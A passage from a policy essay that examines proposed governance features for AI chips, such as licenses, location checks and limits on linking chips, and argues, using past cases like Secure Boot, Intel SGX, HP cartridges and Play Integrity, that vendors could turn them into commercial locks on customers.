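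Schoen proposed a change called Owner Override, which would let an owner who was physically at the computer order the chip to sign a report containing whatever fingerprints the owner chose. A remote attacker couldn't do this, so a bank could still detect tampering that the customer didn't know about, but it could no longer tell which software the customer had installed on purpose. Schoen accepted that this would rule out some uses, such as stopping cheats in online games or trusting calculations done on strangers' computers. He wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the consortium's members had so far resisted the idea.

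In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold (2003) thought the override would not fully prevent lock-in, because a company could seal a secret inside its own program and refuse to deal with any program that lacked it, whatever the report contained. He also thought the override would ruin every use of attestation in which the owner might cheat. He instead proposed a legal rule under which services would receive true reports but could reject a customer's software only for security reasons. AOL could then refuse an unsafe messaging program, but could not refuse a program merely because Yahoo made it. He acknowledged that a company can easily give a security reason for a commercial decision.

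For AI chips, only Bechtold's approach would work. A location check has to be reliable even though the chip's owner may be a smuggler, and an override would let the smuggler choose which location the chip reports.

### Which predictions came true?

Few of the predicted restrictions appeared on PCs. Linux still runs on ordinary computers, and Microsoft did not seal Word documents against rival programs. In a 2011 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, his research group's blog, Anderson wrote that the trusted computing initiative had "petered out after widespread opposition". There were also practical obstacles, which the Linux developer Matthew Garrett described in *A short introduction to TPMs*. Many PCs had no TPM, many TPMs lacked the certificate needed for attestation, and no trusted public body existed to vouch for them. A website that required attestation would have turned away much of its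 audience.

Some of those obstacles have since gone. Windows 11 has officially required a TPM since 2021, and a few online games, such as *Battlefield 6*, now require Secure Boot to block cheats, which also excludes people who play on Linux. In 2023 Google engineers proposed letting websites request attestation from a visitor's browser, a plan very close to Schoen's example. Google dropped the proposal within months, after rival browser makers and many users objected.

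Anderson's predictions were more accurate for devices that their makers had locked from the start. He expected that publishers or courts could withdraw electronic books after people had bought them. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the company that had sold them lacked the rights. Amazon didn't need a TPM to do this because it already controlled the Kindle's software.

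### Secure Boot on PCs and tablets

*The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Cory Doctorow, Boing Boing, 2012) describes two ways to set up the same security chip. In one, the chip comes with a fixed set of trusted keys, and the owner can't start software that the holders of those keys haven't signed. In the other, the owner chooses the keys, and the chip reports whether the software matches them. Microsoft released products of both kinds that year.

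In September 2011 Anderson had heard that Microsoft wanted PCs to have a start-up check that owners could not turn off, which would have kept Linux from running. Microsoft denied this, but left PC makers to decide whether owners could turn off the check, called Secure Boot. The certification rules Microsoft published that December required PCs with Intel or AMD processors to let owners turn Secure Boot off or install other keys. The rules prohibited both on tablets with Arm processors, which would run a version of Windows called Windows RT.

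Microsoft's December rules gave PC owners a guarantee that its September statement hadn't, though the company may have intended to protect them all along. Start-up malware is no more dangerous on a tablet than on a laptop, so security doesn't explain why tablets got the opposite rule. Microsoft had few tablet customers to lose, and Apple's iPad, then the leading tablet, was locked too.

Windows RT sold badly, and in 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold tablets and related costs. Owners could not start other systems until 2016, when two researchers published a signed file that turned off the check. The file had been left on some devices by mistake.

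The Free Software Foundation Europe warned in *Secure Boot* that Microsoft could extend the tablet restrictions to other devices at any time. Microsoft has not done so on PCs, although with Windows 10 it let manufacturers omit the off switch. Linux users still depend on Microsoft in practice. PCs come with Microsoft's keys, so most Linux distributors ask Microsoft to sign a small start-up program instead of making users install a key. A certificate that Microsoft used for this expired in June 2026. Programs already signed with it keep working, but an older PC may need an update before it accepts programs signed with the replacement key.

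### Intel's approval of enclaves

In 2015 Intel introduced SGX, which lets a program run part of its code in an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system can't read. Under a feature called launch control, the processor stored the fingerprint of a public key and started an enclave only if the holder of the matching signing key had signed or approved it. On the first processors the key was Intel's, and owners couldn't replace it.

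Developers could test enclaves in a debug mode that left their contents open to inspection. To sell software with protected enclaves, they needed a commercial license from Intel. Intel said it vetted applicants because the ability to launch an enclave puts a developer in a position of trust. This concern is reasonable because malware could use an enclave to hide from antivirus programs.

Linux developers were not persuaded. In *SGX notes from KS/LPC*, Lutomirski (2017) complained that, as far as he knew, a developer had to sign a confidentiality agreement to learn how to apply for Intel's approval. He acknowledged that launch control might hinder malware but called it "just licensing", because an enclave would protect its contents equally well without that approval.

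Intel's Jarkko Sakkinen submitted the first Linux driver for SGX in April 2016. In *SGX Upstreaming Story*, Sakkinen (2019) summed up the driver's problem as "Only Intel blessed enclaves". In a longer set of notes, Lutomirski wrote that Linux should require that developers be able to write and share enclaves without paying a fee or signing a contract, and that a computer's owner be able to decide which enclaves it runs. He also wanted to discourage computer makers from using firmware to lock Intel's key in place.

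Intel responded with flexible launch control, which lets the operating system replace the fingerprint with one of its own. The SGX code in Linux works only on processors with this feature. Christopherson (2020) wrote in *x86/{cpufeatures,msr}: Add Intel SGX Launch Control hardware bits* that Linux "does not and will not" create enclaves where somebody else has the final decision. The one exception lets a virtual machine use SGX under the older arrangement. Linux released its SGX support in February 2021, almost five years after the first attempt.

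Answering a developer on Intel's forum, Scott said Intel had removed its list of approved developers mainly because the open-source community never liked it. Developers still needed a license for older processors and for Intel's original attestation service. A company could therefore run any enclave it liked on a new server, but it needed Intel's agreement to use that service to prove to others what it was running. Intel closed the service in 2025. By then it had introduced a replacement that data centers can run themselves, although the certificates still trace back to Intel.

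The Linux developers had leverage because most cloud servers run Linux, and Intel needed cloud companies to adopt SGX. Owners of home computers gained little. Intel dropped SGX from consumer processors starting with the 11th generation, according to Phoronix's *Intel SGX2 Support Coming With Linux 6.0*. One of SGX's main uses on home PCs had been copy protection for Ultra HD Blu-ray films, much as Anderson had foreseen. PCs with the newer processors can't play those discs with the official software.

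### AMD processors that work in only one brand of server

AMD's Epyc server processors leave the factory unlocked, but when one first starts in a board that uses Platform Secure Boot, the system permanently blows fuses that tie the processor to the server maker's signing key. After that, according to a statement AMD gave ServeTheHome in 2020, the processor works only in boards whose firmware is signed with the same key. A processor that has been used in a Dell server with Platform Secure Boot enabled will work in another Dell server but not in a Lenovo server.

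In 2018, ServeTheHome's reviewers found by accident that a processor they had tried in a Dell server would no longer start in their other machines.

The lock has a real security purpose, because it stops the processor from running firmware that an attacker has altered, remotely or during shipping. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* reports that Dell acknowledged its processors would work only in other Dell servers, but considered moving them elsewhere "a rather limited use case". The reviewer spoke to vendors and a few large customers and concluded that the customers wanted the feature. One reader who bought Dell servers wrote that they didn't care what happened to the chips afterwards.

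The lock affects people who buy the processors secondhand. Recyclers often take old servers apart and sell the processors, and nobody can tell by looking at a processor whether its fuses have blown. In April 2026 the reseller IT Creations was offering a 96-core Epyc for $4,595 with the warning "Dell systems locked" in its name. TechRadar reported that the risk of getting a locked processor discourages companies from buying through third parties. The lock also helps server makers charge more for processor upgrades. A customer who buys a server with a cheap processor and replaces it with a better one from elsewhere can resell the cheap one only to owners of the same brand of server.

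HPE, another large server maker, told ServeTheHome that it builds its firmware check into a management chip on its own boards and burns nothing into the processor. The two designs may not stop exactly the same attacks, but HPE's shows that a server can check its firmware in hardware without making its processor unusable in other makers' servers. Dell may have chosen AMD's version purely for security, but it had no commercial reason to avoid locking processors, since every used processor that won't work in a rival's server leaves more demand for new ones.

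The practice has spread. Lenovo confirmed that it uses the lock in its servers (ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*) and later extended it to some desktop computers (ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*). ServeTheHome suggested adding a setting that would free a processor for resale by permanently barring it from secure servers, but thought this would create other problems for buyers.

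### HP's ink cartridges

HP's security argument is much weaker. On September 13, 2016, many of its OfficeJet printers began rejecting cartridges with other companies' chips. HP said at the time that it was protecting its innovations and intellectual property. It apologized for communicating badly and offered the affected printers firmware without the check. But it kept what it calls "dynamic security" on other models, and updates to those printers can block chips that rivals designed to pass the earlier checks.

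In January 2024, HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, told CNBC that a cartridge could carry a virus into a printer and from there into a network. A researcher in HP's bug bounty program had shown that a reprogrammable cartridge chip could attack a printer through a bug in the printer's software. But HP knew of no such attack in practice, and fixing the bug would protect customers whatever ink they used. In the same interview, Lores called a customer who doesn't print enough or doesn't use HP's supplies a bad investment. Lexmark had the same commercial interest in its cartridge chips.

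The lock may even make printers less secure, because owners who want to keep using cheap cartridges have a reason to refuse all updates, including those that fix real security flaws.

HP has paid a settlement and a fine over the lock but has not had to abandon it. It settled an American class action for $1.5 million in 2018, and Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million in 2020, largely for not telling buyers clearly about the restriction. Under another American settlement in 2025, owners of certain models can decline updates that contain dynamic security, but the class received no money.

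### Phones that fail Google's check

Google's Play Integrity service does on phones roughly what Schoen feared on PCs. When an app requests a check, Google's software on the phone collects evidence, including a signed report from the phone's security hardware. Google turns the evidence into a verdict, and the app's developer decides how to respond. Many banks look for a verdict that a phone normally gets only if it runs a version of Android that Google has certified. Manufacturers get certification along with a license for Google's apps.

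GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, doesn't have that certification. Pixel owners can install it and set the phone's start-up check to accept GrapheneOS's key. Many banking apps run on it normally, but some apps won't run because GrapheneOS fails Google's check.

Until 2025, hobbyists could often fool Google by making a phone pose as an older model that couldn't produce a hardware report. In May 2025, Google began requiring hardware evidence by default on phones running Android 13 or later. To get the strongest verdict, these phones must also have had a security update within the past year.

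That last condition is a sensible security rule, but the ordinary verdict doesn't require it. A certified phone that hasn't been updated for years can pass, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails. GrapheneOS's developers argue from this that the check protects Google's licensing more than it protects users. They add that Android's own hardware attestation identifies their system by its key, so a bank could accept it without Google's help. Few banks seem to have done this work for such a small number of customers.

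The basic arrangement seems unchanged in 2026. A group of European companies led by the German phone maker Volla reportedly began work that spring on an open alternative called UnifiedAttestation, which will help only if banks and other app developers adopt it. Google offers banks a convenient test that its licensees pass, without telling the banks to reject GrapheneOS, and each bank has its own reasons for using the test.

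### The iPhone as a precedent

CNAS cited the iPhone's block on unauthorized apps in both of its 2024 reports as evidence that governance features are feasible. The later report, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, also praises Apple's security module as a reliable design that protects customers, in contrast to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for the US government.

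The example supports the engineering claim well, since Apple has for years enforced a signature rule on more than a billion phones that other people own. But Apple also decides which apps are unauthorized. For most of the iPhone's history, consumers could get apps only from Apple's store, where Apple took up to 30% of many digital sales. In *Epic v. Apple* (2021), a US judge accepted that Apple's control of apps had security benefits, but she found it unfair under California law for Apple to stop developers from telling customers about other ways to pay.

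Since March 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores. Apple still checks and signs the apps they sell, which preserves much of the security function. But Apple also found another way to charge developers. Under terms it introduced that month, those who used other stores owed €0.50 for each annual installation after the first million. This suggests that if a government forbade one commercial use of a security check on AI chips, the vendor could still invent another.

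### Who held the key, and who objected

| Case | Who held the key | Could the owner change it? | Who objected, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM attestation on PCs | the chip, with services judging its reports | no, but the owner could turn the chip off | researchers and activists, before wide use | little lock-in |
| Secure Boot on PCs | Microsoft, by default | yes | Linux developers, before launch | owners kept control |
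| Secure Boot on Windows RT | Microsoft | no | the same people, before launch | locked until a leak in 2016 |
| Intel SGX | Intel, later the owner | only on newer processors | Linux developers, before they accepted the driver | Intel dropped its veto |
| AMD Platform Secure Boot | the server maker | no, once the fuses blow | resellers and hobbyists, after sale | lock has spread |
| HP cartridges | HP | no | buyers and regulators, after sale | payments, but the lock remains |
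| Play Integrity | Google | start-up key yes, verdict no | users of other systems, after apps adopted it | exclusion continues |
| iPhone apps | Apple | no | developers and regulators, after years of use | other stores in the EU |

People argued about all of these cases, and people rarely campaign against a feature that causes no trouble, so the cases can't show how often vendors misuse security features in general.

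The ability to change the key protected owners of PCs and newer Intel servers. It helped Pixel owners less, because they can install their own key and still fail Google's check. An owner who depends on outside services also needs those services to accept the key. A data center would need the same acceptance from a regulator, a cloud customer or the chipmaker if it had to prove something about its chips to them.

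Early objections helped most when the objectors had something the vendor needed. Linux developers could withhold support that Intel wanted for its servers. People objected to Windows RT just as early, but Microsoft didn't need them to sell tablets. Objections after the sale mostly led to payments or partial concessions, and it took a new law to open the iPhone to other app stores.

Large customers don't necessarily protect anyone else. AMD's biggest buyers could probably have stopped the processor lock, but they wanted the security it provided. Most of the harm fell on people who would buy the processors years later and had no part in the negotiations.

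## What commercial uses could AI chip governance features have?

Most features that researchers have proposed for governing AI chips would also help a vendor charge by use, set different prices in different countries, or control who resells and repairs its chips. Some researchers see this as an advantage. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), Aidan O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms. They suggest chip features could help companies enforce such terms and segment the market. Vendors can already do much of this without a mandate. A mandate would mainly make the features harder for customers to avoid.

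### Operating licenses

An operating license is meant to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, and to let a government stop chips in an emergency by withholding new licenses. In Petrie's design, called offline licensing, each license is a small signed file. It contains one chip's identification number, a serial number for the license, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

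Once its firmware has passed secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has already used, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key.
3. If any check fails, it reports that it has no license and does no computing.
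4. If all of them pass, it records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

A company with 100,000 chips would need about 5.4 million of these licenses a year, so it would have to automate the process.

Now suppose that the vendor signs the licenses and sells them for $82 each, or about 50 cents per hour of running time.

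| | Regulator's license | Pay-per-use contract |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the license | chip number, serial number, allowance | same |
| When the allowance runs out | chip halts | same |
| Who holds the signing key | regulator | vendor |
| How the owner renews | shows that it may have the chip | pays |
| Reasons to refuse | smuggling, a dangerous AI project | an unpaid bill, or a breach of the vendor's terms |

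A commercial lock would differ from a governance lock only in who holds the key and what the lock is for. Because the manufacturer signs the firmware, it could replace the regulator's key with its own, or make the chip require signatures from both.

Petrie suggests that manufacturers could deliver the regulator's licenses from their existing servers, so the regulator wouldn't have to run its own. If owners had no other way to get a license, a manufacturer without a key could still withhold it until they paid a bill.

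Some customers might welcome paying by use. Instead of selling a chip for $30,000, a vendor could charge $8,000 plus 50 cents per hour of use. A data center that ran the chip nonstop for five years would pay $29,900, about the same as the one-time price, while one that ran it half the time would pay $18,950. Printer makers similarly collect more from heavy users than from light ones by charging for ink.

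Petrie's version would be unfair to those light users, because a chip loses the rest of its current license when it powers off. An owner who switched it off every night would use up an $82 license each day for perhaps $6 worth of computing. To keep the unused part of a license, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner can't.

Petrie would prefer to record used licenses by blowing spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip had 100 and blew one per license, it would use them up in less than two years and could never run again. A regulator could avoid this by issuing licenses of about 18 days, which would make the fuses last five years. A vendor that wanted to sell replacements might prefer shorter licenses.

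Licenses could also block resale. The chip doesn't identify its owner, but the license issuer can ask who owns it, and Petrie's application form could include the owner, location and purpose. If a vendor issued licenses only to the first buyer, its used chips would be worthless to anyone else and would stop competing with its new ones.

An expired license could stop a chip altogether, but O'Gara and colleagues also consider slowing the chip down or restricting a single function, such as memory transfers. A vendor could then sell a cheap license that runs the chip slowly and an expensive one that runs the same chip at full speed. The slowed chip would be a damaged good whose speed the vendor could restore or reduce again every week.

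O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system already deployed commercially. Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter, which had to recognize what owners were computing. He roughly estimated that a first version would take three months and a sturdier one six. A commercial version would presumably take about as long, so engineering difficulty doesn't explain why vendors haven't put weekly licenses on the AI chips they sell.

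### Usage meters

Governments may want to know how much computing went into an AI model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A meter in each chip could count the work and sign the total, as Intel's did, and a regulator could add up the readings.

Clock cycles measure little more than how long a chip has been on. O'Gara and colleagues list other things to meter, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy, and data sent between chips. Metering these would let a vendor charge by workload. At a tenth of a cent per terabyte sent between chips, for example, an owner would pay $8.64 a day for a chip that sends 100 gigabytes per second while training a large model, and nothing for a chip that runs a small model by itself.

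This would separate the two customers without a second product or a detector for AI training, because the customer who values the chip most would identify itself through its use of the chip.

### Location verification

Export controls limit which countries may receive advanced AI chips, and smugglers usually get around them by shipping chips through a third country. A location check could reveal this. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes.

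Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so its reply to a landmark there would take at least 25 milliseconds over fiber. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since network congestion also causes delays. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location when they can't rule it out, which would sometimes cause trouble for honest owners.

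The system looks cheap. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They estimated that the system would also need 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

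A vendor could use the same location check for regional pricing. If it sold a chip for $30,000 in one country and $20,000 in another, traders would buy in the cheaper country and ship to the more expensive one. Since *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, a company can't use US patent law to stop such imports after it has sold the product abroad. A chip that worked only in the region where the vendor sold it would stop them anyway. The vendor would need to pair the check with a way to halt the chip, or at least refuse to support chips that had moved.

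The method is too imprecise for some commercial uses. It can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a data center or an office across the street, so it couldn't enforce NVIDIA's data center clause. It also couldn't reproduce the lock that Dragon Sector found on Polish trains, which used satellite positioning to identify individual workshops. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellite signals to locate chips near sensitive borders, but data centers would probably need to install antennas.

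### Attestation of workloads

A developer might want to prove to a regulator that it ran a required safety test, or trained a model without certain data, while keeping the model secret. It could run the test or training in a protected part of the chip, which would sign a report on the software and data used. A less detailed method would only identify the type of work. For instance, thousands of chips running steadily and exchanging data in a particular pattern would suggest training.

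A vendor could require a report showing that a customer runs only approved software before providing support or a lower price. It could then reject programs that use a rival's libraries, much as apps that rely on Google's Play Integrity reject phones with an uncertified version of Android. It could also charge more for training models than for running them, or look for customers who rent out chips licensed only for their own use.

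Classification has the same weakness as the mining limiter, because customers can disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues mention adding pointless calculations or splitting a job between data centers. This could make classification useless to a regulator looking for one secret training run, but a vendor could still earn money from an easily fooled classifier. If the disguise wastes a tenth of a customer's computing, the customer will pay any surcharge smaller than the value of the lost tenth.

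### Limits on how many chips may be linked

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A limit on linking chips together would stop an unauthorized buyer from assembling a supercomputer but leave each chip useful for smaller jobs.

One design assigns chips in advance to a fixed group, called a pod, and allows only slow connections outside it. Another gives every chip a cryptographic identity. Before two chips exchange data, each verifies the other's identity and checks that the link wouldn't take it over its own limit on partners. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can raise that limit. To enforce it, chips could encrypt everything they send, and the authority could give out only enough keys for the permitted group.

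This may be the most commercially valuable feature. A limit of eight chips would not hinder a small business but would make the product almost useless to a company training a frontier model. That is close to McAfee's ideal lock, which leaves the restricted version worth no more to a rich buyer than to a poor one. A vendor could sell the same chip at two very different prices and charge customers to raise the limit as their business grew.

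The identity check would also let a vendor exclude other companies' products. If its chips exchanged data only with devices it had approved, a customer couldn't add a rival's accelerator to the same fast network. Repairs would also depend on the vendor, as they do under parts pairing. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips in a pod as an unsolved problem. If 5% of the chips in a 1,000-chip pod failed each year, the owner would need the vendor's approval for 50 replacements a year.

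### Compulsory firmware updates

If somebody finds a way around a governance feature, the fix works only on chips whose owners install it, so regulators may want to make updates compulsory. In Petrie's plan, the owner installs the new firmware and raises the chip's version counter, and the chip attests that this has happened. If owners refused and a government couldn't compel them by law, it could stop giving them favorable treatment in future export applications.

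Owners could then no longer refuse a change they didn't want. A vendor could put a security fix and a commercial restriction in the same signed file, and the owner would have to accept both.

The vendor could also make owners replace working chips by ending firmware updates. Unsupported hardware usually keeps running on its last firmware. But if chips needed recent firmware to get their next license, five-year-old chips would halt once the vendor stopped writing updates for them.

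### What NVIDIA already collects

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software shows how much a vendor can learn from its customers' chips without a mandate. When NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, the company said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent can read the machine's state but not change its settings, and its source code is public so that customers can check what it collects. The agent sends its readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where customers see their chips on a dashboard and get warnings about faults. The service is free. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous fault data from all users and plans to use it to predict failures.

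NVIDIA's documentation explains why the agent collects each item. The right-hand column below adds what a vendor could infer from some of these items.

| Data | NVIDIA's reason | What else a vendor could infer |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number | warranty, returns, inventory | whether a chip has changed hands |
| Public internet address | auditing and tracing outside access | roughly where the chip is |
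| How busy the GPU is | capacity planning | whether the customer has chips to spare or will soon need more |
| Use of each type of arithmetic unit | performance tuning | whether the customer is doing AI work or scientific simulation |
| Traffic over NVLink | finding bottlenecks | whether the customer is training large models |
| Maker and model of the main processor | compatibility | which rivals' parts the customer buys |
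| Driver and firmware versions | compatibility and security | who is declining updates |

The list doesn't include the customer's models, data or program names, and there is no evidence that NVIDIA uses the readings to set prices. But a salesperson who knew that a customer's chips were in constant use would have little reason to offer a discount.

In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that foreign neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) would have to use Fleet Intelligence for export control audits. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. The requirement means NVIDIA will receive detailed readings from companies that compete with neoclouds it partly owns, such as CoreWeave.

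Customers may have little choice about accepting the tool. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells NVIDIA hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt it "by all means" if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence provides weaker evidence of location than a signed and timed reply would. The documentation lists the internet address but no response times, and an owner can disguise the address by routing traffic through another country. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays. NVIDIA's servers check each chip's firmware daily by attestation, but in the version NVIDIA released in May 2026, this worked only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which are newer than the H100. An H100's owner could presumably alter the agent's public code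 and send false readings.

The agent cannot halt or slow a chip, so a vendor that disliked the readings would have to respond another way, such as by refusing to sell the customer more chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025. Before it was introduced, Representative Bill Foster, now a cosponsor, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Of these, the bill includes only the tracking.

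Representative Bill Huizenga offered a June 2026 version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of checking whether exported data-center AI chips had gone illegally to a forbidden destination. Location pings would qualify, but so would on-site inspections or regular statements from a trusted company that it could account for every chip. A vendor might therefore comply without adding anything to its chips. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and make designers and sellers supply the information.

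The text's only provision on disabling chips limits the government. Nothing in the text may be read as directing the department to require a feature that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only in certain places). The text doesn't stop a vendor from adding its own kill switch or using one to collect a fee.

It also doesn't limit how vendors use the data. The department would have to ask the public how companies should share information securely, and prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity in any later improvements, but these provisions are about leaks and hackers. A vendor that learned from a location check that a customer had moved or sold its chips could use this in its next price negotiation.

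One way of complying with the bill could affect competition. A company headquartered in the United States could vouch for its chips abroad by certifying that it kept secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. That would suit large American cloud companies, but it would discourage them from using independent repairers or selling old chips on the open market. Companies that specialize in tracking shipments of sensitive technology also stand to gain. Six of them support the bill, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

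The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. This is one congressman's account, but it fits well with NVIDIA's decision less than three weeks later to make foreign neoclouds verify their chips' locations.

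The act was not yet law in early December 2026. In mid-November it was one of three chip security bills that might go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. On December 3, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described location trackers as one of several measures before Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of these measures would pass.

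### What a mandate would add

Vendors already have the basic parts of every feature in the catalogue.

| Feature | What vendors have without a mandate | What a mandate could add |
|---|---|---|
| Operating license | subscriptions for NVIDIA's GPU-sharing software; Intel's paid unlocks | an expiring license for all computing, on every brand of chip |
| Usage meter | Intel's signed meter readings; Fleet Intelligence | readings that customers may not withhold |
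| Location verification | Fleet Intelligence, for foreign neoclouds | landmarks, and coverage of all exported chips |
| Workload attestation | attestation of firmware | reports on what customers compute |
| Linking limit | GeForce cards without NVLink or direct transfer | an adjustable limit on data center chips |
| Firmware updates | signed firmware and version counters | owners who can't decline |

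Most importantly, a legal requirement would prevent customers from avoiding the feature by changing suppliers. Some buyers would switch to AMD if only NVIDIA's chips halted every week without a new license. If the law required this of every maker's chips, no maker would lose customers by including the mechanism, and each could later attach a fee to it at little cost. Competition would still limit the fee, because a rival could choose not to charge one, but it would help less for customers with years of software written for NVIDIA's CUDA, who would find it harder to switch.

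Governments would also want features that are much harder to break than a vendor needs, because a smuggler or a hostile state may spend heavily on defeating a lock. An ordinary data center will pay a fee if that is cheaper than getting around the lock. If security designed to stop states raised the cost of unlocking a chip from $500 to $5,000, a vendor that controlled the same lock could charge up to $4,500 more before customers had reason to break it.

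The Chip Security Act would add little of this in its June 2026 form. It covers only exported chips, allows inspections in place of technology, and doesn't call for licenses, workload reports or limits on linking chips. Its main commercial effect would probably be to give vendors a legal reason to collect location data from many more foreign customers. It has no rule about what else vendors may do with that data.

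## Would vendors use governance features to control customers, and what could prevent it?

Vendors would probably use governance features commercially against some customers, mainly those who already own many chips and plan to buy few more. They have less to gain from pressuring large, growing buyers, who can place their next order elsewhere. Most proposed safeguards restrict who may refuse a license, but few would restrict the company that writes the firmware.

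### Vipra's argument

Vipra (2024), in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, compares governance features to the digital locks on films and music. Those locks tied customers to one provider, helped a few companies dominate their markets and made some works impossible to preserve. Temporary licenses would give a chip's designer, its manufacturer or the US government similar power over how its owner uses it. Nobody openly proposes the chip features for commercial reasons, but Vipra thinks they might end up mainly protecting companies' intellectual property. Because so few companies sell advanced AI chips, Vipra expects new competitors in AI to suffer.

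The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) calls governance features conceptually very similar to media locks in their design, enforcement and implementation.

A similar design means that vendors could misuse the features, but it doesn't show that they would. The security chips in PCs could have supported most of the restrictions that Anderson predicted, and few of those restrictions appeared. Vipra relies partly on function creep, in which a technology spreads beyond its original purpose, as when police adopt facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance. In that example, the police control the tool and benefit from its new use. Vipra says less about how a chip vendor would benefit, which depends on what a mandate would change for the vendor.

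### If every chip has the lock

Rohlf points out that a governance feature protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary would buy one without it. An effective mandate therefore has to cover all vendors.

If a mandate required every vendor to include the lock, customers couldn't avoid it by switching vendors, but they could avoid a fee by switching to a rival that didn't charge one. A mandate is more dangerous for people who have already bought their chips.

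Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips with three years of useful life left, and that replacing each one with a rival's chip and adapting the software would cost $18,000. The vendor could charge up to $6,000 per chip per year for license renewals before replacement became cheaper. Over three years it would collect $18 million. But suppose the customer responds by buying all its future chips elsewhere, and the vendor earns $20,000 profit on each chip it sells. The vendor then comes out ahead only if the customer would otherwise have bought fewer than 900 more chips from it.

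Fees on chips already sold are a risk for a university that bought one cluster with a grant or a startup that can't afford to expand, but not for a cloud company that doubles its fleet every year. While demand for AI chips grows quickly, most large buyers are safe. If sales of new chips slowed, vendors would find fees on old ones more attractive.

### Security as an excuse

A vendor can easily pass off a refusal or a delay as a security measure, which is hard to do with a fee. When a vendor holds up a license for a compliance review, a customer who is about to order from AMD can't tell whether the vendor is looking for smugglers or putting pressure on them.

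NVIDIA already sets rules for its customers' businesses without any lock in the chips. It has told data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies under new contracts, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter, and NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the report. There is no sign that NVIDIA made the rule for profit, and Washington has tried for years to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. But NVIDIA's sales staff reportedly passed the rule on verbally, so a partner would have no document to use in challenging it or checking whether competitors had received the same instruction.

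A law requiring license checks would only partly protect a vendor from competition claims. In *Commission and France v. Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that competition rules apply to what companies do on their own initiative, not to what legislation forces them to do. Such a law would excuse a vendor for including the checks, but not for charging $6,000 to renew a license. In the United States, the Supreme Court was reluctant in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) to add antitrust duties in an industry where a regulator was already protecting competition. A chip vendor might cite that case, but the comparison would be weak because protecting competition isn't an export control agency's job.

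A vendor can profit from using safety or security as an excuse for a lock, even if the excuse eventually fails. HP and Deere both defended their locks on those grounds, and regulators took years to get concessions from them. Data centers often replace AI chips within about five years, so a vendor could collect fees for most of a chip's life before anyone made it stop.

### Does it matter that the lock is already paid for?

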